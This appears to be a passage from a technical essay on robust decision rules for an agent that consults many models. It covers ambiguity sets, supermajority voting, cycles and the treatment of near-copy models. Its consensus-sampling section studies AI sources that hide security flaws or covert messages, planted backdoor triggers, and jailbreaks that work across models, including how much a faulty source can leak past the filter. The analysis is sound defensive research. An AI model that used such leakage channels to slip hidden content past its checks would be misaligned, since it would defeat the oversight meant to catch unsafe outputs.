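The cap leaves the agent unprotected against any model that deserves a weight greater than ε. Suppose the spillway has a 5% chance of being cracked, P₀ leaves this out, and ε is 0.005. The agent opens the gate, although opening it is worth −40.5 on average. The designer can prevent this mistake for known hazards by including them in P₀. If P₀ gave the crack a 5% chance, the trusted gain would be −40.5 and the agent would keep the gate shut at any ε. So ε only has to cover hazards that P₀ leaves out or underestimates, which are the ones whose probability is hardest to judge.

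Epsilon-contamination also gives a weaker guarantee than the relative cut. If α is low enough, the relative cut probably keeps the true model in the set with its full weight, and the agent then takes no action that is worse than the default under that model. Epsilon-contamination protects the agent only if the right probabilities are close enough to P₀ to belong to the class. If the spillway is cracked, opening the gate is certain to cause a disaster, but the probability of that disaster is at most 0.005 under every distribution in the class. The agent will therefore open the gate, even though one of its contaminating models describes the crack correctly.

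## How large should the set of models be?

A designer can allow for error by mixing a fixed share of arbitrary models into a trusted one, or by admitting every probability distribution within a distance r of a reference distribution R. The distance measure determines which kinds of error this second set, called a "ball", covers.

### What each distance lets in

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the common measures of distance between distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If R gives a dam failure a probability of 0.001, a ball of radius 0.01 around R includes distributions that give it as much as 0.011. Epsilon-contamination with a share ε moves a distribution by at most ε in total variation.

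The relative entropy of P with respect to R, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

the sum over all outcomes z of P(z) × ln[P(z)/R(z)].

If P gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under R, the formula's value is infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains P. Swapping P and R in the formula gives a different ball. Its members can give positive probability to outcomes that have zero probability under R, but they must give positive probability to every outcome that is possible under R.

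Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where the work of moving sand is the amount moved times how far it travels.

Suppose opening the reservoir gate yields a utility of either +10 or −1,000, so the agent breaks even when the probability of disaster is 1/101. The table shows the smallest radius at which each ball prevents the agent from opening the gate, with Wasserstein distance measured in units of utility.

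| Distance | R gives disaster 0 | R gives disaster 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | never blocks | 0.0138 |
| Relative entropy, P and R swapped | 0.0100 | 0.0066 |
| Total variation | 0.0099 | 0.0089 |
| Wasserstein | 10 | 8.99 |

If the reference model treats the disaster as impossible, a relative-entropy ball never blocks the opening. The ball then excludes the contrived twin B, but also the possibility of a cracked spillway that the reference model left out.

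If distance is measured in utility, a Wasserstein ball of radius r lowers the expected value of an action by at most r, even if losses have no limit. A disaster a thousand times worse is about a thousand times further away, so it can have only about a thousandth of the probability under any model in the ball. With a total variation ball, the worse disaster can have the same probability, so the expected loss grows a thousandfold.

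The result changes if the designer instead uses Wasserstein distance, measured here in centimetres of water. Suppose the reference model gives probability 1 to a flood peaking 10 cm below the top of the dam. A Wasserstein ball of radius 10 cm around it contains a model in which the water reaches the top with probability 1. The total variation distance between those two models is 1, the maximum, and the relative entropy is infinite. Wasserstein distance therefore suits a designer worried about slightly wrong measurements, while total variation suits one worried about events missing from the model.

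### Models that the data could not tell apart

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent set the radius by how hard it would be to detect an error in the reference model. They consider an analyst who guesses which of two models produced a set of data by picking the one with the higher likelihood. The detection-error probability is the average of her error rates when the first model is true and when the second is. It is 50% if the models make identical predictions, and otherwise falls as she gets more data. The designer picks a threshold, such as 10%, and admits rival models whose detection-error probability against the reference model is at least that high.

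Suppose the reference model puts the chance of disaster at 0.001 per opening, a rival puts it at 1/101, and the analyst has watched 100 openings. Her best rule is to choose the rival if she has seen any disaster. She is then wrong about 10% of the time if the reference model is true and 37% of the time if the rival is, which averages to 23%. The rival stays in the set until she has watched about 340 openings if the threshold for this average is 10%, or about 130 if it is 20%. Models that predict a higher chance of disaster drop out sooner.

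Detection error depends only on how informative the data could have been, while the likelihood-ratio cut depends on the data actually observed. The detection-error method therefore needs a reference model that already fits the data well.

It also needs data about the action in question. While the gate is shut, the detection-error probability for G and B stays at 50%, so any threshold up to 50% admits B, and B still keeps the agent from opening the gate.

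### Keeping a promise without covering the truth

Distributionally robust optimisation applies the worst-case rule to a set of distributions built from data. The set is usually a confidence region, which contains the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. At 95%, an agent that plans for the highest expected loss in the set underestimates its true expected loss at most 5% of the time.

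The set can be much smaller and still give this assurance. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) shows why with the example of a newsvendor who orders 30 papers without knowing the demand. Lam simulated 30 days of demand 1,000 times. Each time, he used the swapped form of relative entropy to build a ball around the observed frequencies, then checked whether the true expected loss lay between the lowest and highest expected losses under the distributions in the ball.

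When the ball's radius was chosen so that it contained the true distribution 95% of the time, the range of expected losses included the true one in 99.6% of runs with five possible demand levels and in every run with ten or more. The ball was larger than necessary because it allowed for errors in the probability of every demand level, while the newsvendor needs only one number, the expected loss.

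For k demand levels and n days of data, the usual radius for the ball of plausible models is the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. Lam used 1 degree of freedom instead. With 20 demand levels and 30 days, this cuts the radius from about 0.50 to 0.06, and the range of expected losses across the ball still included the true expected loss about 95% of the time. When demand is continuous, the ball contains only distributions over the values already observed, so it cannot contain the true distribution. With enough data, the range still includes the true expected loss about 95% of the time. An agent that compares many possible decisions needs a somewhat larger radius than one that evaluates a single decision.

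According to Kuhn and colleagues, Gupta showed that a ball of the same swapped form is the smallest convex set that meets a Bayesian version of the guarantee.

Other researchers have shaped the set around the decision. *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (2023) first finds a limit that the true expected cost is very unlikely to exceed, then includes every distribution whose expected cost is within it. The set can contain very inaccurate distributions, but none gives an expected cost above the limit. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) makes a similar point about plans with many steps. A plan's estimated value is safe if, at each step, the worst model in the set gives a result no better than the true model would when both are applied to that estimate. The set doesn't have to contain the true model. For an agent that needs all its models to agree, the number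 of models matters less than how bad the action looks under the worst one.

Some of the remaining caution comes from assuming so little about the true distribution. In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) prove that, when someone may have corrupted the data, a set combining relative entropy and total variation is the smallest that contains the true distribution with a given confidence. If the designer can assume a particular family of distributions, the set is never larger than one based on Huber's estimator.

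Lam's smaller ball would be dangerous at the reservoir. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 5%, so opening the gate is worth −40.5 on average, and the agent has watched 30 openings. There is a 21% chance that all 30 were safe, in which case every distribution in the ball gives disaster a probability of zero and the agent expects exactly +10. The guarantee should fail at most 5% of the time, but here it fails at least 21% of the time, because 30 observations are too few to reliably include a rare disaster. If nobody has opened the gate before, the agent has no data to build the ball from.

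### Wider agreement for graver choices

Both calibrations use the same radius for a trivial choice as for a grave one. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, instead gives the decision-maker a family of nested sets. Small sets contain only the distributions she finds most credible, and larger ones add more remote possibilities. She weakly prefers an action a to the default d exactly when

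E_P[u(a)] ≥ E_P[u(d)] for every P in D(a, d).

D(a, d) is the set she uses for this choice. It depends only on the stakes, and higher stakes never give her a smaller set. The version of Bewley's rule with ties is the special case in which she uses one set for every choice.

Hill separates an agent's beliefs from her tastes. The nested sets represent how confident she is in her beliefs, while D represents how much confidence she wants before acting. Two people with the same nested sets could still disagree about whether to act, because one demands more confidence than the other. For a group, he suggests thinking of the levels as ranks, with some judgments shared only by cabinet ministers and others by every elected representative.

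His example is an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Fifteen draws with replacement have produced nine black balls and six white. One bet on the next ball pays 15 if it is black and loses 10 if it is white. Another pays 1.5 million if it is black and loses 1 million if it is white. Both bets break even if 40% of the balls are black, so a Bewley agent must accept both or refuse both.

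Suppose the agent uses a 90% confidence bound for small stakes and a 99% bound for large ones. With the 90% bound, the proportion of black balls is at least about 40.4%, so the small bet is worth at least +0.09 and the agent accepts it. With the 99% bound, the proportion could be as low as 28%, so the large bet could lose almost 300,000 on average and the agent refuses it.

The reservoir agent could treat its twenty models the same way. Suppose the small set contains the nineteen models under which opening the main gate is worthwhile, and the large set adds the one under which it isn't. Opening a small valve next to the gate is worth +0.1 under the nineteen and −10 under the twentieth. If the agent uses the small set when the stakes are below 100 and the large set otherwise, it opens the valve and leaves the gate shut. This rule makes precise the idea of using a trimmed set for minor actions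 and the full set for dangerous ones.

The designer also has to define the stakes. Hill lists several definitions without choosing between them, including the worst result that either option could produce and the largest difference between the two options in any state of the world. The choice matters if someone can raise the bet on the urn one unit at a time. Each step changes the result by at most 15, so an agent that measures stakes by the difference treats every step as trivial. After 100,000 steps, it holds the large bet that it would have refused if offered all at once. An agent that measures stakes by the worst result stops partway, because the possible loss keeps growing.

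Hill's theory allows for this pattern by weakening transitivity. In a series of bets, a person may prefer each bet to the previous one but have no settled preference between the first and the last. These preferences never form a cycle, but an agent can still drift into a grave risk if each new bet becomes its default.

### How much doubt is reasonable?

None of these methods determines how wide the set should be when there is hardly any data. A series of online essays argues that, for effects on the whole future, the set should be very wide. The argument starts from unawareness, meaning that some relevant possibilities have not occurred to anyone. People can group these into a "catch-all" hypothesis, but they have little basis for estimating what it contains. The possibilities they think of may also be a biased sample, because people notice ideas that interest them or that their friends discuss.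 Dividing the future into more detailed categories doesn't help much, since each category still covers very different outcomes.

The author then applies the unanimity test and recommends suspending judgment when the distributions disagree about which strategy has better consequences overall. The worked example concerns research on controlling AI systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend. In one scenario, the research lowers by 2 percentage points the chance that such systems determine the long-term future. The chance of control by benevolent humans rises by 1 point, that of control by malevolent humans by 0.1 and that of other futures by 0.9.

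Suppose a future under rogue AI is worth 0.7, malevolent human control is worth −0.2, and all other futures except benevolent human control are worth 0. The research has a net value of +0.0058 if benevolent human control is worth 2, but −0.0122 if it is worth only 0.2. The sign changes when benevolent human control is worth 1.42, which is well inside the range the author considers plausible. The author calls these ranges wild guesses, so the example shows how wide ranges lead to suspended judgment, but not that the ranges should be that wide.

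Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, think reasonable sets are narrower. They argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. They think a catch-all hypothesis is enough to represent unawareness, and that their estimates are reasonable after allowing for it. Their pessimistic case assumes 10^14 expected future people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe from AI, and $1 billion of spending that removes only 0.001% of that risk. This gives 0.001 lives saved per $100. They doubt that any reasonable set contains a distribution this pessimistic, though they find it clearer that nobody should adopt it as their single best estimate.

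This reply doesn't fully answer the argument for wide sets. Saving 0.001 lives is a small benefit, whereas the essays claim that the spending might do harm on balance. Greaves and MacAskill say elsewhere that it would be too pessimistic to think such work is at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. But they don't argue in detail that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms under every distribution in the set.

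The case for wide sets is also incomplete. One reader of the essays objected that if people search hard for ways a plan could backfire and find only far-fetched ones, that is evidence that the plan probably won't backfire. The author's point about biased sampling weakens that evidence, but doesn't remove it unless the search was almost certain to miss the real dangers.

The essays also don't support staying with a default. They give doing nothing no special claim over the alternatives, so a unanimity agent would stay with the default only because of Bewley's inertia. The essays also accept that people can often estimate local effects well enough to act on them. Their argument gives the reservoir agent little reason to use a very wide set if its utility function covers only flooding and water supply over the next year, but it applies in full if the function covers all future consequences.

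### When the default is the danger

A set that grows with the stakes can let the objector block an action when the agent most needs to act. Suppose the river is rising. Under the nineteen models, the dam will fail unless the agent opens the small valve, so keeping it shut is worth −1,000 and opening it is worth 0. Under the objector, keeping it shut is worth 0 and opening it is worth −10. Opening the valve is better by about 999 on average. The stakes are 1,000, whether the designer measures them by the worst result or by the largest difference, so the agent consults all twenty models. The objector then blocks the action, and the valve stays shut during the flood, even though the agent would open it in a quiet season, when doing so hardly matters.

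A designer could avoid this by measuring the stakes only by how much worse the action might be than the default. Hill notes that his framework allows the stakes to depend on the status quo. The valve's stakes would then be 10 in both seasons, so the agent would consult the nineteen models and open the valve. This change wouldn't help with the main gate if the objector still predicted a loss of 1,000 from opening it.

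Hill also describes two ways to make a choice that can't wait. A person can rely only on beliefs that are firm enough for the stakes, or use all her beliefs, including hunches. An agent that treated a failing default as a forced choice could take the second approach and fall back on its smallest set of models, in which case it would open the main gate. The designer would then have to decide which models' predictions are enough for the agent to treat the default as unsafe. If one model were enough, a contrived model that predicted disaster from keeping the gate shut could make the agent abandon its caution.

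## What is lost if most models must agree rather than all?

A designer can keep the whole plausible set and require less than full agreement, instead of deciding which models to consult. Under a supermajority rule, the agent takes an action if it has higher expected utility than the default under at least a share q of the models. The share can be measured by count or by posterior weight. At the reservoir, opening the gate has higher expected utility under nineteen of the twenty models. Those nineteen are 95% of the set by count and 99.9% by weight, so with q = 0.9 the agent opens the gate on either measure.

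Requiring most models to agree, rather than all, blocks fewer good actions when the models make mistakes independently. If 100 models are each right 99% of the time, requiring unanimity allows only about 37% of good actions, while requiring 95 approvals allows more than 99.9%.

Counting approvals also means discarding models because of their verdicts on an action. At least nineteen of twenty models approve an action exactly when it beats the default in every forecast left after the agent drops the one worst for that action.

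### How many models have to be right

Under a supermajority rule, having the true model in the set no longer protects the agent, because the other models can outvote it. If the spillway is cracked but only one model includes the crack, the agent opens the gate anyway.

To get a guarantee back, the designer has to assume something about how many models are right. Suppose that at least s of N models correctly judge whether an action is better than the default. A harmful action then gets at most N − s approvals, so the rule blocks it if N − s is less than qN. A good action gets at least s approvals, so it is sure to pass if s is at least qN. With twenty models, this gives:

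| Approvals required | Correct models needed to block a harmful action | Correct models needed to pass a good action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 19 | 2 | 19 |
| 15 | 6 | 15 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 |

If an agent needs approval from nineteen of its twenty models instead of all twenty, one mistaken objection no longer stops it, but at least two models must detect a hazard to block an action. This loses little safety if the models' errors are independent. If each model had an independent 90% chance of detecting a crack, the chance that nineteen or more would miss it would be negligible. But if nearly all the models share a flaw, there may be no second model that detects the hazard, and the agent would then act despite a correct objection. Having many models gives even less protection if many of them are near-copies of one another.

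Counting by weight instead limits the probability of a mistake. If the posterior weights are right, an action that passes has at most a 1 − q chance of being no better than the default. This limit applies to each action separately, so with q = 0.99, an agent that takes 100 such actions could expect one of them to be a mistake. The limit also does not restrict how harmful that mistake is.

A vote also leaves out the size of the gain or loss each model predicts. If all twenty reservoir models had equal weight, opening the gate would be worth −40.5 on average, yet 95% of the models approve it. A vote can also block an action with a high average value. An action worth +1,000 under twelve models and −1 under the other eight averages almost +600, but it fails at any q above 0.6.

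A high enough threshold prevents the first error. If an action gains at least g under every model that approves it and loses at most L under the rest, the condition from epsilon-contamination applies with ε = 1 − q, and the action's average is positive if

q > L/(g + L).

For the gate this is 1000/1010, or about 0.99. With twenty equally weighted models, only unanimity meets that threshold.

### Going round in circles

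Unlike a unanimity agent, a supermajority agent can end up back at an option it has left. Suppose three models assign these utilities to three options:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A is better than B under models 1 and 3, B is better than C under models 1 and 2, and C is better than A under models 2 and 3. An agent that requires a two-thirds majority and treats each accepted option as its new default will move from A to C, then to B, and then back to A. If each switch reduces value by 0.1, the agent ends each cycle 0.3 worse off under all three models.

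A higher threshold can rule such cycles out. Suppose a cycle runs through m options, and at least a share q of the models approves each step. At most a share 1 − q fails to approve any given step, so at most m(1 − q) fails to approve one or more of the steps. If m(1 − q) is less than 1, some model approves them all, which is impossible because A would have to be better than itself under that model. A cycle among m options therefore can't happen if

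q > (m − 1)/m.

Greenberg (1979) proved in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* that this threshold is exact. With m options, there is always one that no other option beats if and only if the required majority is above (m − 1)/m. To see why a lower threshold fails, take m models that rank the options in the same circular order, each starting one place further along. For each option, all but one of the models prefer the option just before it in the circle, so every option is beaten if the required majority is (m − 1)/m or less.

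The Nakamura number of a voting rule is the size of the smallest collection of winning groups with no member in common. For a rule that requires r approvals from n voters, it is n/(n − r), rounded up. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) credits an equivalent formula to Bezalel Peleg and to Ferejohn and Grether's *On a class of rational social decision procedures* (1974). *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) restates Nakamura's theorem that cycles are impossible exactly when there are fewer options than this number. If the reservoir agent requires nineteen approvals out of twenty, its Nakamura number is 20, so cycles are impossible with up to nineteen options. Requiring eighteen approvals lowers that limit to nine options.

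The share of models that must agree to rule out cycles approaches 100% as the number of options grows. With ten options, more than 90% of the models must agree, and with a hundred, more than 99%. A planning agent may easily have more plans than models, and then only full agreement rules out cycles.

A more sophisticated voting rule would not avoid this. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, studied every rule that never cycles and meets three conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and compare two options using only how the voters rank those two. When there are more options than voters, some voter must be able to veto at least a minimum share of the pairwise choices, and that share approaches 100% as the number of options grows. The single-model veto therefore returns unless the rule violates one of these conditions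 or uses more than rankings. Averaging avoids the problem by using the size of each gain and loss.

The result is less severe if the options form a convex set of dimension d and every model's preferences over them are continuous and convex. Greenberg's theorem then guarantees that any majority above d/(d + 1) leaves some option unbeaten. For example, if the only choice is how far to open the gate, and each model has one best setting with results getting steadily worse on either side, any majority above one half is enough. That pattern is plausible for ordinary flood control but doubtful if only the middle settings would shake the gate loose.

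### Are cycles common enough to matter?

Cycles are rare in randomly generated votes. A blog post by MacIver (2017) describes a result by Yves Balasko and Hervé Crès, who drew the shares of voters holding each possible ranking uniformly at random. With seven options and a required majority of 54%, the probability of a cycle is below about 10^−50 by their formula.

*Consistent Linear Orders for Supermajority Rules* (Okumura, 2023) cites a later finding by Craig Tovey that cycles are rare in this setting because the rule leaves so many pairs of options unranked. An agent stays with the default when a pair is unranked, so the rarity of cycles is less reassuring than it looks. The models in a plausible set are also not a random sample of rankings, so the finding may not apply to them.

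Okumura illustrates the cost of a high threshold with four options, a, b, c and d. Of the voters, 70% prefer a to b, 66% prefer b to c, and 64% prefer c to a, while 60% prefer each of these three to d. Requiring more than 64% agreement breaks the cycle among a, b and c, but it also no longer ranks d below any other option. If d were the default, the agent would stay there even though a majority prefers each alternative.

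One way to break a cycle is to overrule its weakest majority. *Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (Nehring and Pivato, 2013) gives an example in which 65% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c and 60% prefer c to a. The paper argues that the ranking a, b, c represents the group best because it goes against only the 60% majority. This method uses only the sizes of the majorities, so the agent would still overlook a rare disaster.

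Keeping the default fixed may be simpler. If the agent compares every option with the original default, it can't cycle, though it still needs a way to choose among the options that pass. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) combines this kind of comparison with an overall ranking for referendums. An option can replace the status quo only if it beats the status quo by the required supermajority and also ranks above it overall. One stated purpose of such requirements is to stop the status quo from cycling.

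### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a related idea to systems that generate text or images. Each system, or source, gives a probability to every possible output. Some sources may be faulty in ways that no one can detect by looking at their outputs. For example, a source might produce code with a hidden security flaw. The designer has k sources and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones.

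The algorithm runs for up to R rounds. In each round it picks a source at random, draws an output from it, and looks up the probability that every source gives to that output. It releases the output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

Otherwise it discards the output and tries again. If it has released nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

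Suppose there are three sources and s = 2. If they give an output probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, the two lowest average 0.0105 and all three average 0.011, so the algorithm releases the output about 95% of the time. If one source gives an output a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it 0.0001, the algorithm releases it about once in 3,000 times.

The main theorem concerns risk, meaning the probability of producing an output from some unsafe set. It states that

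risk of the algorithm ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest sources).

In each round, the algorithm draws an output with a probability equal to the output's average probability across all k sources. Multiplying by the release probability cancels that average, so the chance of drawing and releasing a given output is the average of its s lowest probabilities. This is at most the average over any fixed group of s sources, including the s safest. Summing over all unsafe outputs, each round's risk is at most the average risk of the s safest sources, and the risk over R rounds is at most R times that.

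If each safe source has a one in a million chance of producing an unsafe output, then the chance of an unsafe output over four rounds is at most four in a million, whatever the other sources do. This bound holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define which outputs are unsafe. It requires only that s of the sources are safe, even if they are a minority.

Kalai and colleagues also describe the guarantee as a limit on the faulty sources' influence. The algorithm behaves exactly as if R outputs were drawn from the safe sources alone, and the faulty sources could affect only which of those was released, or whether any was. With R = 4, there are five possible outcomes (one of the four outputs or none), so a faulty source can pass on at most about 2.3 bits. This limit applies to a single request, and the leakage can add up over many requests.

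### When the algorithm abstains

An algorithm that always abstained would meet the risk bound, so Kalai and colleagues also bound how often theirs abstains. If each round releases something with probability Z, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R. Z depends on how much the safe sources overlap. To measure the overlap of a group of sources, they take the lowest probability that any source in the group gives each output and add these up over all outputs. The overlap ranges from 0 for sources with no output in common to 1 for identical sources.

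If more than half the sources are safe, the probability of abstaining is at most

(1 − D/s)^R,

where D is the largest overlap among any k − s + 1 of the safe sources. With three sources, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, this is 0.9^R. Getting it below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also multiplies the risk bound by 44.

The proof requires a group of k − s + 1 sources because any group that large must include one of the s sources with the lowest probabilities for a given output. The whole group can be safe only if s is at least k − s + 1, which means that a majority of the sources must be safe. As in the earlier count of correct models, preventing harm requires fewer sound sources than getting something done.

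Setting s = 1 again lets any one source veto an output. The lowest probability that any source gives an output then limits its chance of release, so the algorithm's risk is at most R times that of the single safest source. But one faulty source can force the algorithm to abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the others would produce. With one round, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator follows the same rule, except that it asks for help instead of abstaining. Setting s = k makes the algorithm release its first draw, so it simply mixes the sources.

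In the reservoir example, each of the twenty models can be treated as a source that recommends its better action with certainty, and abstaining as keeping the gate shut. With s = 1, the gate always stays shut. With s = 2, the two lowest probabilities for "open" are 0 and 1, so the gate opens with probability 1/2 in each round. With s = 11, that probability is 10/11. If the spillway is cracked, only the objector is a safe source, so the assumption behind s = 2 is false, and the bound on risk is at least 1 for two or more rounds.

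For any set of sources, no other method can abstain less often than the algorithm without a worse guarantee on risk, or offer a better guarantee without abstaining more often. In practice, it is hard to find sources that overlap. Kalai and colleagues note that even harmless language models may hardly overlap on long answers, because small differences in style add up. Sources overlap more easily on short answers, such as yes or no. They also suggest having large models write brief hints for a small, trusted model that produces the final answer.

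The sources must also fail separately. A hidden trigger planted in one source's training does little damage, since an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the sources. But some prompts that get around a language model's safety training work on many models at once, and consensus sampling offers little protection against those.

### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random strings of 64 bits, with three sources and s = 2. One safe source chose each bit by a fair coin flip, the other safe source made each bit a 1 with probability 0.52, and the faulty source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. They ran 20,000 trials for each setting.

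The algorithm suppressed longer messages much more strongly. A one-bit message appears in half of all random strings, so the algorithm has almost no basis for rejecting a string that contains it. The fair source produces a particular 16-bit message only once in 65,536 strings, so a string containing it stands out. The algorithm abstained less often with more rounds, as the theory predicts. The two safe sources overlap by about 0.87, far more than one could expect from two language models writing an essay.

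The second test used an image generator and 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources were ordinary copies of the generator. The third hid a number in images that looked normal.

| Method | Abstained (95% interval) | Released a faulty image (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| R = 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
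| R = 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

The one-third figure for plain mixing was derived from the set-up, not measured. The intervals are wide because there were only 30 prompts, and the zero abstentions at R = 4 were partly luck. With two identical ordinary sources and a faulty one that assigns zero probability to their images, each round releases something half the time. The true abstention rate at R = 4 is therefore 1/16, or about 6%, and a run of 30 prompts would have no abstentions about one time in seven.

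The test was also easy. The ordinary sources overlapped perfectly, and the faulty source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made that source as easy to spot as possible. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a check that the mechanism works on real image probabilities, and it can't support much more than that.

### Removing the option to abstain

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that always answers. This algorithm records the outputs it rejects. If all R rounds fail, it shortlists the rejected outputs with the highest release probabilities, up to s of them. For each shortlisted output, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the sources assigned to it, then returns the output with the largest total.

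This adds a term to the bound on risk, which becomes

R × (average risk of the s safest sources) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the probability that the fallback step returns something unsafe. The paper argues that the extra term becomes negligible as R grows, but that depends on Z. If the sources overlap so little that Z is 0.001, the algorithm still reaches the fallback step about 90% of the time after 100 rounds. With R = 1, the shortlist contains only the output just rejected, so the method is the same as plain mixing.

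The last step can also favour a faulty source. In the image test, the faulty image has probability 1 under its own source, so it is selected whenever it reaches the shortlist. By my calculation, Reliable Consensus Sampling would release a faulty image about 22% of the time at R = 2 and 4% at R = 4, whereas consensus sampling would almost never release one.

The paper's own experiments simulated sources from the output probabilities of several language models and counted how often the final answer came from a safe source. When fewer than half the sources were faulty, consensus sampling abstained 72% of the time and answered from a safe source 20% of the time. Reliable Consensus Sampling never abstained and answered from a safe source 83% of the time. Faulty sources therefore supplied the answer to about 8% of requests under consensus sampling and 17% under Reliable Consensus Sampling, but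 their share of the answers given fell from 28% to 17%. An answer from a faulty source isn't necessarily unsafe, so these figures measure harm only indirectly.

The second comparison matters more for a service that has to answer every request. When an agent with a safe default abstains, it only misses a gain, so the rise from 8% to 17% matters more for that agent.

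## What if several models are near-copies of one another?

Supermajority rules and consensus sampling both count models, so their results depend on how many versions of each model the designer included. Two research groups might start from the same river model and change a few settings, or one engineer might save six versions of one forecast. The unanimity rule doesn't have this problem. An exact copy gives every action the same expected utility as the original, so it blocks only what the original already blocks. The worst-case rule doesn't have it either, because repeating a number doesn't change the minimum.

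A near-copy can block an action that the original model allows, but only if the original's estimate of the action's gain over the default is small. If the two models' expected utilities never differ by more than d, their estimates of the gain differ by at most 2d, so the near-copy cannot block an action if the original's estimate is more than 2d.

Near-copies sway a rule that counts models much more easily than one that requires them all to agree. At the reservoir, nineteen of twenty models approve of opening the gate, or 95%. Adding five copies of the objector cuts approval to nineteen of twenty-five, or 76%, which fails an 80% threshold. With a 98% threshold, the original objector is enough to keep the gate shut, but adding thirty copies of one approving model raises approval to 49 out of 50, and the gate opens. If the spillway has a real crack that only the objector includes, those copies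 have overridden the one correct warning. Dropping a fixed number of forecasts has the same weakness. An agent that drops the single worst forecast opens the gate when there is one objector, but keeps it shut if that objector is copied.

Copies can't distort a unanimous decision, but they don't make it any safer. If all twenty models descend from one that left out the crack, requiring them all to agree protects the agent no better than consulting one of them.

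### Splitting one theory's weight

Counting by posterior weight solves the problem if the copies split the weight the original would have had. But splitting the weight can make a copy too light to pass rules that test each model separately. One such rule is the relative cut, which drops a model if it has less than a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier models.

Suppose the objecting theory has a weight of 0.01 and α is 0.002. Listed as a single model, it stays in the set, and the agent keeps the gate shut. If the designer instead lists it as ten versions with a weight of 0.001 each, none of them gets into the set. The nineteen other models weigh 0.99 together, and the first version brings the total to 0.991, so it would need a weight of at least 0.002 × 0.991, or about 0.00198. With all ten versions excluded, the agent opens the gate. Opening it has an expected value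 of −0.1 at these weights, so even an agent that simply averaged over the models would have kept it shut.

Splitting the approving models can have the opposite effect. In the original example, the objector has a weight of 0.001 and the other nineteen models have about 0.0526 each. If each of the nineteen were split evenly into 53 near-copies, every copy would weigh slightly less than 0.001. The objector would then be the heaviest model, and the relative cut always keeps the heaviest model.

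The safety guarantee also gets weaker. Bengio and colleagues' theorem for the relative cut allows duplicate theories, but α has to be small compared with the prior weight of a single copy. In the earlier example, with a prior weight of 0.05 and α at 0.0004, the chance of ever dropping the true theory was at most 0.8%. If fifty copies share that weight, each has 0.001 and the bound rises to 40%. Merging exact copies and adding their weights before the cut restores the original bound, because Bayes' rule changes all the copies' weights by the same factor. The likelihood-ratio cut doesn't need this step, since it ignores prior weights.

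### Deciding which models are copies

Exact copies are easy to merge, but for near-copies the designer needs a measure of similarity. One option is to give each model a vote worth

1 / (1 + the sum of its similarities to all the other models),

where similarity is 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as predictions move apart. Six identical objectors then get a sixth of a vote each, and if the nineteen approving models are all very different, approval returns to 95%.

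The designer must still choose how far apart two models must be to count as different. If the six objecting models differ slightly and the chosen distance is tiny, each counts as a separate model and approval is 76% again. Approval is also 76% if the distance is huge, because all the models then count as copies of one another and get equal weight.

Voting theorists have studied a related problem since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman asked what happens if similar candidates enter an election. A group of candidates are clones if, on each ballot, they all compare the same way with any given candidate outside the group. If a voting rule is independent of clones, adding a clone of one candidate can't change whether the winner comes from that candidate's group. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), of the well-known rules Tideman examined, only the single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates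 one by one and transfers their votes, passed this test. He then designed a rule called ranked pairs, which passed in all but a few cases, and a later modification removed the exceptions.

Tideman's rules deal with cloned candidates, so they would help an agent choose among many near-identical plans, such as opening the gate at 9:00 or at 9:01. They wouldn't stop the reservoir's copied models from outvoting the rest, because those models are voters. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) describes a two-stage procedure for candidates that a designer could borrow. It groups each set of clones into one "meta-candidate", runs the voting rule, and then runs the rule again within the winning set. For models, the first stage would give each group of similar models a single vote.

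Past data are a poor guide to which models belong together. The contrived twin B matches G on every reading until the gate opens, so the two are identical by any measure based on those readings. Suppose the designer merges them into a weighted average. If B has a fiftieth of G's weight, the merged model values opening the gate at 10 − 1010/51, or −9.8, which blocks the action. If B has a thousandth of G's weight, the value is about +9, and B's prediction no longer blocks the action. The same would happen to a correct model that differed from G only by including a crack.

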